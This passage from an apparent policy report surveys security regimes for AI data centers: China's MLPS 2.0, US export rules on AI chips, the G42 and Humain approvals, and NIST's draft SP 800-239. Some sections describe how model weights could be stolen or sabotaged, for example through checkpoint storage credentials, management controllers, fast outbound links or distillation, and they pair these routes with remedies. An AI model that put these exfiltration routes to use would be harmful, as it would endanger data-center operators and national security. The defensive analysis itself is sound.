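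MLPS 2.0 would also apply to the example site if the site were in China. Network operators in general must grade their systems, according to Protiviti's *What is the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS) 2.0 of China?*, so the site would be covered even though it has no government customer. The lack of a government customer exempts it from FedRAMP, the US defense schemes and the Australian framework.

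The site's grade would depend on which harms its operator counted. If a fire destroyed the only copy of the weights, the tenant would lose a very expensive asset, and serious harm to one company gives Level 2. But DigiChina's *Translation* (2020) describes the scheme as considering intrusion as well as damage. If a foreign state could steal the model and use it to attack Chinese power grids, the harm to national security would be serious, and the site would belong at Level 4. Level 5 would fit if the theft could decide a war. An operator might defend Level 3 if rival states already had models nearly as good, because the theft would then give them little.

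Operators propose their own grade, and because a higher grade brings tougher requirements, they have a reason to argue for Level 2. Under the official guide, they must at least consider national security, which ISO/IEC 27001 does not require. Police enforcement also gives them a stronger reason to take the grading seriously than the risk of losing a commercial certificate would.

The grades rate the harm that would follow if somebody damaged or broke into the system, so they leave out use risk even though they count harm to the nation. If the site's tenant used its model to identify political opponents for the government, nothing in the grading would count against it. The police who enforce the scheme might themselves use the model. A foreign company that rented chips there could get good protection against thieves, but the site's operator would still answer to the Chinese police.

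## US export rules that approve data centers abroad

The United States approves some foreign data centers indirectly, by deciding whether they may receive American AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, makes this decision and openly considers national power in doing so. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites a 2018 law under which national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science and technology. BIS has to consider which country its decision would strengthen, while an accountant conducting a SOC 2 examination does not have to consider how the result affects national power.

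Export rules also apply to sites that the other US schemes don't cover. If the operator of the example site had built it in Abu Dhabi, the site would still have one private tenant and no government customer, but shipping the chips there would require US permission. This would be true even if a factory in Taiwan made the chips, because they depend on American technology. US officials could then ask who owns the building, who uses the chips and what for. If the operator builds the same site in Virginia, it exports nothing and needs no approval from BIS.

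### Approving a data center in advance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to many other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them. Exporters then needed licenses even for sales the US government had no objection to.

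*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024) created a faster way to export chips to data centers abroad. A data center that becomes a Validated End User (VEU) can receive approved chips without a new license for each sale. BIS adapted the idea from an older program for companies in China and India, whose members included a Boeing composites plant in Tianjin. Data centers can apply from any country where the chips require an export license, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia.

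Either the data center or its supplier can apply. The application must normally list current and potential customers, and it must disclose any business with organizations on US sanctions and export blacklists. It also describes the site's guards, networks, staff access, suppliers and compliance with NIST guidance, along with the computing power each intended use needs.

The host country's government must also give the United States assurances about the "safe and secure use of the technology". Emirati officials would need to talk to the Commerce and State Departments before the operator of the Abu Dhabi site could get approval. FedRAMP has no equivalent requirement, since it involves only a supplier and the agencies that buy from it.

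Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then review the application. They look at the applicant's record, its relationships with other companies and the host country's own export controls. If they approve, BIS sends a letter that lists the permitted chips and any conditions, tailored to the risks. For example, BIS might forbid the site from supplying more than a set amount of computing power to a country of concern.

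An approved data center must report to BIS every six months on its stock of chips, how it uses them, and who its customers are. It must also let US officials inspect its records on site. BIS can suspend or revoke the approval.

BIS would learn more from these reports about what happens inside the example site than an ISO/IEC 27001 certifier normally would, but the reports still depend on the operator's honesty. An inspector can detect diversion fairly easily by counting chips and comparing serial numbers with shipping records. The inspector would find it much harder to confirm that a rack described as "training a language model" was not searching for flaws in another country's encryption.

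The program was small. BIS expected about ten applications, and a company that failed to get approval could still apply for ordinary licenses.

### How the diffusion rule rationed chips

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a much broader rule on the spread, or diffusion, of advanced AI. BIS reasoned that exporting advanced models, or the chips to make them, creates some risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer is trustworthy and the country is an ally. But it accepted that the world would lose much of AI's benefit if only American companies had the chips, and that American developers might need to build abroad to stay ahead. It therefore tried to limit where computing power accumulated without stopping exports altogether.

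The rule created a worldwide licensing requirement with several exceptions, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. Buyers in 18 close allies, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Germany, could mostly avoid needing a license by certifying that they met certain conditions. Exports to Macau and to countries under an arms embargo remained almost entirely barred. Every other country received a limited allocation for 2025 to 2027.

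BIS counted chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The older H100 has the same score. A buyer could import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year under an exception for small orders:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,700 chips

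The White House summarized the larger limits as numbers of advanced chips. A country outside the allied group could import about 50,000 under its standard allocation, and a company with a national approval could buy up to about 320,000 over two years.

Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) explains the two new kinds of VEU status, universal and national approvals. A universal approval let a company from the United States or an allied country build data centers in many places. A national approval covered one country, whose government needed an arrangement with the United States.

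Companies with universal approvals had to limit how much of their computing power they placed abroad. Under the conditions published by BIS, they could put no more than 25% outside the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power at home. For an American company with the equivalent of 1,000,000 H200s, the limits would be:

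- At least 1,000,000 × 50% = 500,000 chips in the United States
- At most 1,000,000 × 25% = 250,000 chips outside the United States and the allied countries
- At most 1,000,000 × 7% = 70,000 chips in any one country outside that group

The company would need at least four such countries to use its full allowance of 250,000. These limits kept most computing power under American and allied jurisdiction and prevented any one host country from gaining much leverage over an American company.

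### Model weights

The diffusion rule also put the first specific US export control on model weights. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. A company with VEU status could store such weights in an allied country, or elsewhere if an American or allied company owned or operated the building and met the security conditions. Outside the allied group, it needed further permission to train a model of this size, or to fine-tune one using more than 25% of the original training operations. It could run finished models for customers.

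If the example site's trillion-parameter model were above the threshold, its developer could have run the model in Abu Dhabi to serve customers, but would have needed special permission to train it there.

The rule allowed developers to publish their model weights. Export law usually exempts published information, and BIS had good reasons not to restrict open research. But the exemption meant that a developer who needed a license to send weights to one company in Brazil could make the same weights available to everyone, including the Chinese military, without one.

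### The security conditions

The conditions for VEU status are the most detailed US requirements so far that would have applied to a private AI data center without a government customer. The site had to meet the requirements associated with FedRAMP High, plus nine further controls from SP 800-53. An assessor recognized by FedRAMP had to attest to this every year, and that assessor must already have completed a FedRAMP High assessment of a cloud provider.

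The conditions also settled how to rate the weights. The Department of Agriculture official in the earlier example could give a rented model a low confidentiality rating, but BIS required every approved site to rate advanced weights, and the secret methods for training them, as follows:

SC weights = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, HIGH)}

This removes the temptation to ignore harm to the nation. It may also waste some money, because a training site has less need for continuous power than this availability rating implies.

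Other conditions addressed particular threats:

| Subject | What the operator had to do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | Keep a chain of custody, check the chips on arrival, report thefts within 30 days | Theft |
| Building | Have no windows in the server area, and either a constant guard patrol or sensors with a 15-minute response | Theft and sabotage |
| Hardware | Detect and defeat tampering | Sabotage |
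| Seizure | Have procedures to stop anyone from seizing the chips | Foreign control |
| Owners | Show no ownership, control or influence linked to an embargoed country | Foreign control |
| Uses | Prevent use for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other repression | Use |

The operator also had to store the weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For the 2-terabyte file at the example site, with six months taken as 182.5 days, the critical speed is:

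182.5 days × 86,400 seconds = 15,768,000 seconds

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,768,000 seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

That is about one megabit per second, much slower than a home internet connection. A busy chat service could easily exceed it just by sending text to users, so it would need the narrow interface. The same would apply to a researcher's connection, so no one could have had open access to the weights over a fast line. Few security standards have a requirement that depends on the size of the asset being protected.

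The staffing rules were less thorough. People who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services could not have unescorted access to the data center, and those who had worked for other Chinese companies needed extra vetting. Escorted visitors were exempt from these checks, although the operator needed some vetting plan for everyone with access to the site or its systems. Microsoft's use of digital escorts shows that an escort who does not understand the work may provide little protection.

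To review ownership, BIS borrowed the process that the US government uses for facility clearances, but it looked only for links to embargoed countries. A data center wholly owned by the Emirati government could pass, because the test was designed to exclude China and the Emirates were a partner.

The condition on uses came closer to covering use risk than anything in SOC 2, FedRAMP or the US defense schemes. A company that used its approved site to track a government's critics could lose its approval. But a company that built only in the United States and never sought VEU status was not bound by the condition. The forbidden uses also centered on repression and on weapons and military activities of concern to the United States, so an operator could gain great economic or political power in other ways without breaching the condition.

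### Why the rule never took effect

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The firm's later note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), connects the decision to protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

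The allies' complaint was understandable, because only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the favored group. Poland and Portugal faced allocations, while Germany and Spain did not. Companies in the less favored countries had reason to fear getting too few chips, as did chip makers to fear losing those companies' orders.

The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still reflected BIS's views. BIS formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that this removed most of the rule's provisions, including the control on model weights. An American developer can now copy its weights to a foreign data center without a license specifically for weights, although general bans on dealing with blacklisted organizations still apply.

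The October 2024 program predates the diffusion rule, and BIS's summary of the rescission does not mention the program. It is probably still in effect in roughly its original form, with conditions that BIS sets in each approval letter.

### H200s for China

In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to export Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for these chips, which must score below 21,000 TPP and stay under a limit on memory speed.

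Many of the conditions concern the balance between the two countries. The exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for chips and that factories will not switch capacity away from them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may total no more than half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s in the United States, for instance, the limit would be:

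600,000 × 50% = 300,000 H200s

BIS says it wants to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities do not "exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". The cap is a crude way to do this because it applies to each product separately, so a second eligible chip would get its own allowance. But American customers can also buy newer chips that China cannot, so the true gap between the two countries is larger than the cap implies.

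An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. The laboratory must not have a financial interest in any party to the deal or be under Chinese control. This check is useful, but it covers only the chips.

BIS learns much less about the data center that receives the chips. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening customers, and must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Military uses remain forbidden. But the rule doesn't require an assessor to visit the building or a FedRAMP-style attestation. A data center in Abu Dhabi that sought VEU status in 2024 had to accept on-site reviews by US officials. The 2026 rule for China relies mainly on the exporter's certifications, which BIS can check by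 any method it considers appropriate.

The rule keeps BIS's presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers in third countries, so a Chinese company might find it easier to get H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

For many years a Chinese company could legally get around these rules. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note from the law firm Wiley. A company that could not import chips to China could therefore rent the same chips in an approved data center in another country, and the resulting model could end up in China.

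BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, narrows this gap. Exporters now need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in, or with a parent company in, an embargoed country or Macau. The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP. Measured in H200s, this is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

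A rough calculation suggests that the threshold is low enough to catch serious training. An H200 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and training might achieve 40% of that speed. In a year, which has about 31.5 million seconds, 758 chips could perform:

758 × 989 trillion × 40% × 31.5 million ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 operations

At that rate they would take more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations that the diffusion rule used to define an advanced model. A company would need many times the threshold to train such a model in a few months. Smaller customers can still rent chips for ordinary work.

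BIS anticipated that an operator might split a large customer between buildings. If two sites share resources and work as a unified whole, they count together, so 500 H200s at each would exceed the limit:

(500 + 500) × 15,832 = 15,832,000 TPP

The rule also applies if a data center changes its customers after the chips arrive. Sites that already supply significant computing power to Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Operators must investigate who ultimately owns their customers, because a company registered in Singapore may have a parent in Beijing.

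BIS now also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. BIS appears to treat nationality as a proxy for trustworthiness. This saves effort, but an American company can have weak security, and the exemption does not require anyone to check its security.

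The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. That is reasonable for shopping but more debatable for social networks, since a system that chooses what millions of people read could affect political power within a country even if it is useless for designing weapons.

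In its announcement, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. An export restriction written by those bodies is evidently part of wider national strategy, which fits the political reasoning behind these approvals.

### G42 and Humain

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized two Gulf companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each receive chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42's chairman at the time was also the Emirates' national security adviser, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund had set up Humain earlier that year.

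These are substantial quantities. Even if each GB300 counted only as much as an H200, 35,000 of them would come to:

35,000 × 15,832 = 554,120,000 TPP

This is about 46 times the amount that BIS now treats as significant when a Chinese company rents it, and the real figure is higher because a GB300 is much faster. By BIS's measure, one GB300 equals more than two H200s, so 35,000 GB300s equal more than 70,000 H200s. Under the diffusion rule, G42's purchase alone would have exceeded the Emirates' standard allocation of about 50,000. The company would probably have needed a national approval and had to meet its security conditions.

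The public does not know what G42 and Humain agreed to instead. G42 calls its compliance system the Regulated Technology Environment and says it is designed to meet US security and export requirements. The system may be excellent, but outsiders cannot tell from this description whether an independent assessor has tested it, whether US officials can inspect the site without warning, or what happens to the chips if the company breaks a condition. They also cannot tell whether the Emirati and Saudi governments may use the chips for surveillance.

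The approvals create foreign-control risk for both the United States and the host governments. A host government could seize the chips or demand access to the models running on them, and both companies are close enough to their governments that they would find it difficult to refuse such a demand. The United States can stop further shipments of chips and spare parts, so an Emirati ministry that depends on such a site has accepted the sort of foreign influence that France's SecNumCloud rules try to exclude. The US government presumably sees this influence as a benefit, because it gives partners a reason to keep their promises.

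### Data centers within range of an attack

Exporting chips can also move them closer to an enemy, as Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Emirates illustrate. Iran later threatened the Stargate site that G42 and its American partners are building. The more an AI data center contributes to a country's power, the more a rival gains from destroying it. A site may also attract attacks because it symbolizes an alliance with the United States.

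The published export rules barely address attacks by drones or missiles. Guards and windowless walls help against burglars but do little against a drone carrying explosives. The diffusion rule required operators to analyze the capabilities and intentions of an adversary who might damage the site, and a careful operator in the Gulf would have considered missiles. The rule did not set a minimum distance from hostile forces or require air defense. Companies could hardly have provided air defense themselves, so it would have been a matter for the agreement between governments.

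The 7% limit would have helped indirectly, because an American company that followed it would have lost at most 7% of its computing power if an enemy destroyed every site in one Gulf country. Without the limit, a company can concentrate more of its chips wherever electricity is cheap and permission comes quickly.

The consequences of an attack also depend on what the site does. If it only answers questions from local customers and the developer keeps the original weights in the United States, an attack would cost money and interrupt the service, but the developer could run the model elsewhere. An attack on a site training a frontier model could delay the model by months if replacement chips were scarce. The diffusion rule would have kept most such training within allied countries, but the published terms for G42 and Humain do not limit training.

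A site abroad is not always worse than one in the United States. A Gulf site can draw on regional air defenses, and US sites are still vulnerable to hackers and dishonest staff. Customers in the Gulf also get faster service from a data center nearby. These benefits could justify accepting considerable risk to run models there, but they matter less for training, which does not need to happen near customers.

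### Burden, lost sales and secrecy

Companies have reason to complain about the work these approvals require. A VEU applicant has to assemble customer lists, security plans and network descriptions, and involve its national government. BIS estimated in 2024 that submitting its standard application takes 29.4 minutes on average, but that may be true only of the form itself. The November 2026 rule adds checks on the owners of every large customer. A big cloud company can spread this work across many sites, while a small operator may decide that AI chips are not worth the effort.

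Some operators can also fairly complain that the rules changed after they invested. A data center that relied on BIS's old opinions about rented computing power may now have to drop a major customer within 90 days or seek a license it may not get. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's new assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

Lost sales affect security as well as profits. BIS can impose conditions on a data center abroad only while the operator wants American chips enough to accept the conditions. If a Gulf company buys Chinese chips instead, the United States loses the revenue, the reports and the inspections, and China may gain influence over the site. This is a good argument against conditions that do little for security, but a weaker one against strict conditions in general. American chips were clearly ahead when the Commerce Department approved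 G42 and Humain, and a customer who wants the best chips will accept demanding terms. That lead may shrink, so the United States has the most to gain from firm conditions while its chips are still ahead.

Secrecy makes these tradeoffs harder to judge. Some of it is legitimate, because a detailed security plan would help an attacker, customer lists can be commercially sensitive, and a foreign government may promise more in private than in public. But without seeing the conditions, outsiders cannot tell a demanding approval from a political favor. Other countries do not know what they would have to do to get the same treatment, and American companies that rent space at an approved site do not know how far to trust it.

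The Commerce Department could publish the general conditions and withhold site plans and camera positions. BIS already published such conditions in the diffusion rule, which listed the required FedRAMP level, the type of assessor, the staff restrictions and the forbidden uses. For G42 and Humain, the department could disclose the same information, along with how often US officials inspect the sites and whether the companies may train frontier models there.

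## NIST's draft on AI data center security and the gaps in general standards

Most of the security conditions in BIS's diffusion rule came from FedRAMP, a program for cloud services. In July 2025, two months after BIS gave up on enforcing the rule, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers". The plan gives the work to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, together with industry, according to ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025).

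The recommendation concerns data centers for military and intelligence use, which would have to resist the most capable nation-state attackers, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Neither agencies nor companies are legally required to act on the AI Action Plan, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights*.

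NIST held a public workshop on the subject in July 2026 and published a draft, SP 800-239, on July 27. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as implementing the plan's call, but the draft does so only in part. In the draft, Guo and Tomlinson analyze threats and suggest remedies, but they do not set out controls that an assessor could check, so nobody can yet certify a data center against it.

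### Four zones, borrowed from supercomputers

The draft builds on NIST's earlier work on supercomputers for science, which also link many machines to work on one problem. In 2024 NIST published SP 800-223, which divides a supercomputer into four zones and analyzes the threats to it. NIST then worked with national laboratories, companies and universities on SP 800-234, a security overlay for such machines. Guo and Tomlinson apply the same four zones to AI data centers:

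| Zone | What happens there | Why it matters at the example site |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Chips train and run models | The weights are in use here during training |
| Data storage | Disks hold training data, models and checkpoints | Every retained checkpoint is here |
| Access | Users log in, and data enters and leaves | A thief could send the weights out this way |
| Management | Administrators configure and monitor the machines | An intruder here could reach every server |

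The access zone differs most from its counterpart in a supercomputer. A supercomputer mainly serves researchers who have accounts, whereas an AI data center may answer requests from the public and fetch outside documents to help answer them. An AI gateway filters incoming requests and passes them to the right servers.

In a distillation attack, someone can steal much of a model's ability without copying a file, by sending it many questions and training a cheaper model to imitate its answers. Each question may look legitimate, so Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging questions and answers together and looking for suspicious patterns. The example site only trains models, so an attacker would have to send the questions through the tenant's customer portal.

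AI data centers also use less precise arithmetic. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits for each number, but AI training increasingly uses 16 or 8. Lower precision saves time, memory and power, but it also makes the model easier to steal because there is less data to copy. The example site's trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, compared with 8 terabytes at 64.

Some of the threats in the draft could help a saboteur. Faulty chips sometimes pass factory tests and then produce wrong results without an error message, which can corrupt training data or a model's answers. Small errors introduced by an attacker might be hard to tell apart from those of a faulty chip. Researchers have also shown that attacks on a chip's memory can greatly reduce a model's accuracy.

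Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents, which can act without step-by-step instructions, as potential insiders alongside employees and contractors. If the tenant of the example site let an agent restart failed training runs, the agent would need access to the checkpoints. A background check on the staff would not show whether the agent was trustworthy.

### What general standards were not designed for

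Five months before NIST's draft, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published a survey of the standards that data centers already use. It covered SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001, NIST's SP 800-53 and SP 800-171, two broader NIST frameworks on cybersecurity and AI risk, and control lists from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The survey focused on sites that train frontier models and have a single owner and a single tenant, much like the example site.

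The foundation found that the designers of these standards did not have AI training in mind, but that the standards have worked well in the traditional data centers and company networks they were written for. It compared documents with the way training clusters work, so it can identify where an auditor has nothing to check, but not how often attackers have exploited these gaps. Guo and Tomlinson also conclude that established standards for AI data centers are lacking.

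One gap concerns traffic inside the building. An ordinary company inspects data as it enters or leaves its network and puts firewalls between departments. In a training cluster, most traffic flows between chips, which constantly exchange corrections to the weights. Suppose the example site has 10,000 chips, each with a connection of 400 gigabits per second:

10,000 × 400 = 4,000,000 gigabits per second

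If one inspection device could handle 1,000 gigabits per second, the site would need 4,000 of them to inspect all traffic at full speed, and the delay from inspection could slow training. The networks also let one machine read or write another's memory directly, which bypasses the operating system, where security software normally monitors for threats.

Management controllers create another gap. Each server has a small separate computer, called a baseboard management controller, that lets administrators restart, repair and update the machine remotely. It works independently of the server's operating system and can change how the server starts. With eight chips in each server, the example site would have:

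10,000 ÷ 8 = 1,250 controllers

The servers' controllers all connect to a management network. An intruder who got into that network and found a password or flaw that the controllers shared could take over all 1,250 servers. General standards require companies to restrict administrators' access, but an auditor could sample the operating systems of 25 servers and pass the site without examining any controllers. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends isolating the management network and giving it the strongest protection in the facility.

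The controllers, AI chips, network cards and switches all run on firmware, which is software built into hardware. Malicious firmware can survive even if the operator reinstalls the operating system and replaces the disks. General standards call for customers to vet their suppliers, but few companies make the specialized parts of an AI cluster, so a buyer has little power to demand better security.

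WilmerHale advises developers to find out where their suppliers write, update and service firmware, and who ultimately owns each supplier. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* goes further and recommends that governments identify the key components that come from China and move their production to more trusted places. That could reduce the risks of sabotage and foreign control, but building up new suppliers would take time, and firmware from a trusted country can still be insecure.

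Electronic signals can leak too. The intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms deal with this problem, but the Foundation for American Innovation found that data center standards rarely recommend enough protection outside classified sites. A rough calculation indicates what an eavesdropper could get. Suppose a receiver near the example site could pick up 1,000 bits per second. The 2-terabyte file of weights contains 16 trillion bits:

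16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 16,000,000,000 seconds, or about 500 years

A 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second to leak. Leaking signals therefore endanger keys and passwords much more than the weights, although a stolen key might unlock the weights.

### One checkpoint, from chip to storage

Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards do not adequately protect the systems that handle checkpoints.

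At the example site, suppose the training software keeps four numbers for each parameter: the two-byte weight, a more precise four-byte copy, and two four-byte running averages that guide the training. A full checkpoint is then:

(2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes × 1 trillion parameters = 14 terabytes

If the site saves a 14-terabyte checkpoint every hour, it moves 336 terabytes of checkpoints a day, and a thief who only wants to run the model needs 2 terabytes of that.

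The checkpoint begins in the memory of the chips, each holding a small piece. Disk encryption, a common security control, does not protect it there because the chips normally work on unencrypted numbers. Someone who controlled a server through its management controller might be able to read the pieces held in that server's chips.

The servers then send the pieces across the internal network to storage. Many companies use alarms for unusually large transfers. Here, such an alarm would either go off every hour or need a threshold so high that a 2-terabyte copy would not trigger it.

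AI data centers often keep such files in object storage, which has basic commands to save and fetch objects. When a server fails, the training software fetches the latest checkpoint and resumes training. Failures are so common that the software needs standing permission to read the whole model. If an intruder steals the software's credentials and fetches the same checkpoint, the log entry could look like another restart.

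An auditor might find every control working, with a correct list of authorized accounts, encrypted disks and complete logs, even though the model had been stolen.

The thief still has to get the copy out of the building. Large sites have special machines for moving data in and out quickly, since training needs so much of it. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, the 2-terabyte file would take:

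16,000 gigabits ÷ 100 gigabits per second = 160 seconds

Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security sites could limit the speed of these connections, but they do not suggest a figure. BIS gave one in the diffusion rule, which put extra restrictions on any connection fast enough to transfer the weights out within six months.

An attacker who can write to storage could also sabotage the model by altering the latest checkpoint and making a server fail. The software then loads the altered checkpoint and continues training from it, and the later training could make the change hard to trace. The site could reduce this risk by recording a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint when it is saved and checking that it still matches before a restart, but it must keep the fingerprints where the attacker cannot change them.

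### Remedies

Guo and Tomlinson recommend several measures that would make the theft harder. One is zero trust, in which a system checks every request, even from a machine already inside the network. The storage system could check, for example, whether a given program on a given server has a reason to read a checkpoint at that moment. Another is a hardware root of trust, a component that checks software before it runs, which helps detect malicious firmware when a server starts.

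Confidential computing protects the weights while the chips are using them, by processing them in an isolated area that other software, and even the data center's operator, cannot read. This would help the tenant of a foreign-owned site, but it would not stop one of the tenant's own researchers who had permission to export the weights.

For that case, a better remedy is human approval of critical actions. The draft's example is a person signing off before a new model goes into use. A site could also require two people to approve any checkpoint copy that leaves storage. Automatic restarts would still work, because their copies stay inside.

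The draft also describes a way to recover from a failure by recalculating only the lost part of the training step. Guo and Tomlinson propose this to save time, but it could also improve security. If the software fetched fewer checkpoints, an unexpected fetch would stand out more.

The Foundation for American Innovation proposes a quicker way to turn advice into a standard. NIST could start with the high baseline of SP 800-53, identify the controls that do not work in a training cluster, and write an overlay that replaces them. NIST is already preparing overlays for AI systems that address model integrity, training data security and possible misuse (Waters, 2025, *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*). The foundation wants overlays that also cover the infrastructure these systems run on.

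Until such an overlay exists, each AI company has to treat its cluster like an ordinary data center or invent its own controls. Some may do this well, but outsiders cannot easily compare companies that each write their own.

### What the draft leaves out

NIST wrote the draft under the federal law on information security, so it is voluntary for private companies. The draft also does not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve. But the Action Plan made its request for the sake of military and intelligence data centers, and many of their systems are national security systems. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies could adopt NIST's guidance or write their own, and any agency could put the recommendations into a contract. The example site has no government contract, so its operator could ignore the draft.

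The draft covers only what it calls the computing environment. It leaves the site's perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to related work. Guo and Tomlinson discuss threats from suppliers and insiders but do not offer complete protection against them. After the introduction, they use "AI data center" to mean only the computing environment, so a hurried reader could think the draft covers more than it does.

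The related work is probably the "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" that Tomlinson presented at the July workshop. The workshop agenda (NIST, 2026) lists it separately from Guo's talk on the computing environment and also includes sessions on buildings, staff and suppliers.

These omissions matter because an attacker can stop a training run without touching the computers. According to WilmerHale, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026 and raised the temperature, forcing stores to throw away food. A similar attack on an AI data center's cooling system could force the data center to shut down. The operator may also depend on power lines it does not own. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends that federal agencies coordinate across industries on such dependencies and emergency response.

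### Technical threats and the balance of power

According to the Action Plan's preamble, as reproduced in Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan*, breakthroughs in AI and similar technologies have "the potential to reshape the global balance of power". The preamble also predicts new industries and changes in how people live and work. When NIST announced its workshop, it described the shift in power as already happening.

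The draft opens with the new industries and the changes in daily life but leaves out the balance of power. In explaining why monitoring matters, Guo and Tomlinson cite only financial and reputational damage. They include nation-states among the attackers, but they do not set different levels of protection against stronger attackers or discuss what a rival country would gain from a theft.

An engineer can isolate a management controller without knowing any of this, but the stakes affect how much protection is justified. If confidential computing slowed training by 5%, a company might reasonably decline to use it, while a government that feared losing a military advantage might insist on it.

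The draft also describes a "Trust Dilemma" among the users of a model, its owner and the operator of the data center. Users want privacy, the owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator wants to keep out malicious code. None of the three represents the public or another country. The example site's tenant could use its model to break a foreign government's encryption without harming the operator or any user, and the draft's remedies would give nobody a reason to object.

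The draft does not address location, another strategic question. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that governments need to decide which AI work can take place in which countries, and under what conditions. A site that followed every recommendation in the draft could still be in a country whose government might seize it.

### After the comment period

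The public comment period on the draft closed on September 25, 2026. NIST does not appear to have published a revised or final version by early December, which is not a long delay for this kind of document.

Progress on responding to incidents has been more visible. The Foundation for American Innovation had complained that the field had no common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights or tampering with a checkpoint. Without one, two companies might report the same attack differently, or one might not report it at all. In October, NSA (2026) announced joint advice with NIST's AI center and others on preparing for and managing incidents that involve "super intelligence", the government's new term for advanced AI. The center had changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

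More than 400 people attended a workshop on such incidents in May, and NIST announced a report on it on November 2. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes plans to update the agency's general guide to incident response and explore new resources for model developers. NIST also intends to clarify what developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users should each do.

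This work covers a broader range of harm than SP 800-239. It includes harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks on AI systems, so it could in principle apply to some kinds of use risk. However, incident guidance takes effect only when someone decides that an incident has occurred. If the tenant of the example site deliberately used its model to gain power over a rival or a government, it would probably consider the result a success and report no incident.

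## The Security Level 5 draft standard

Security Level 5 (SL5) is a draft standard for AI developers who expect a foreign state to try to steal or sabotage their models. It is based on the highest of five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organization, tried to specify how strong an attacker an AI data center should be able to keep out. NIST's draft, which came two years later, does not specify this. SL5 fits the example site better than the other schemes do, because it was written with model weights in mind and does not depend on a government customer.

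### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and compiled 38 "attack vectors", or ways to steal model weights. They range from guessing passwords to bribing employees and taking over the building with soldiers. RAND generally included a method only if someone had used it in a real attack or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to appear.

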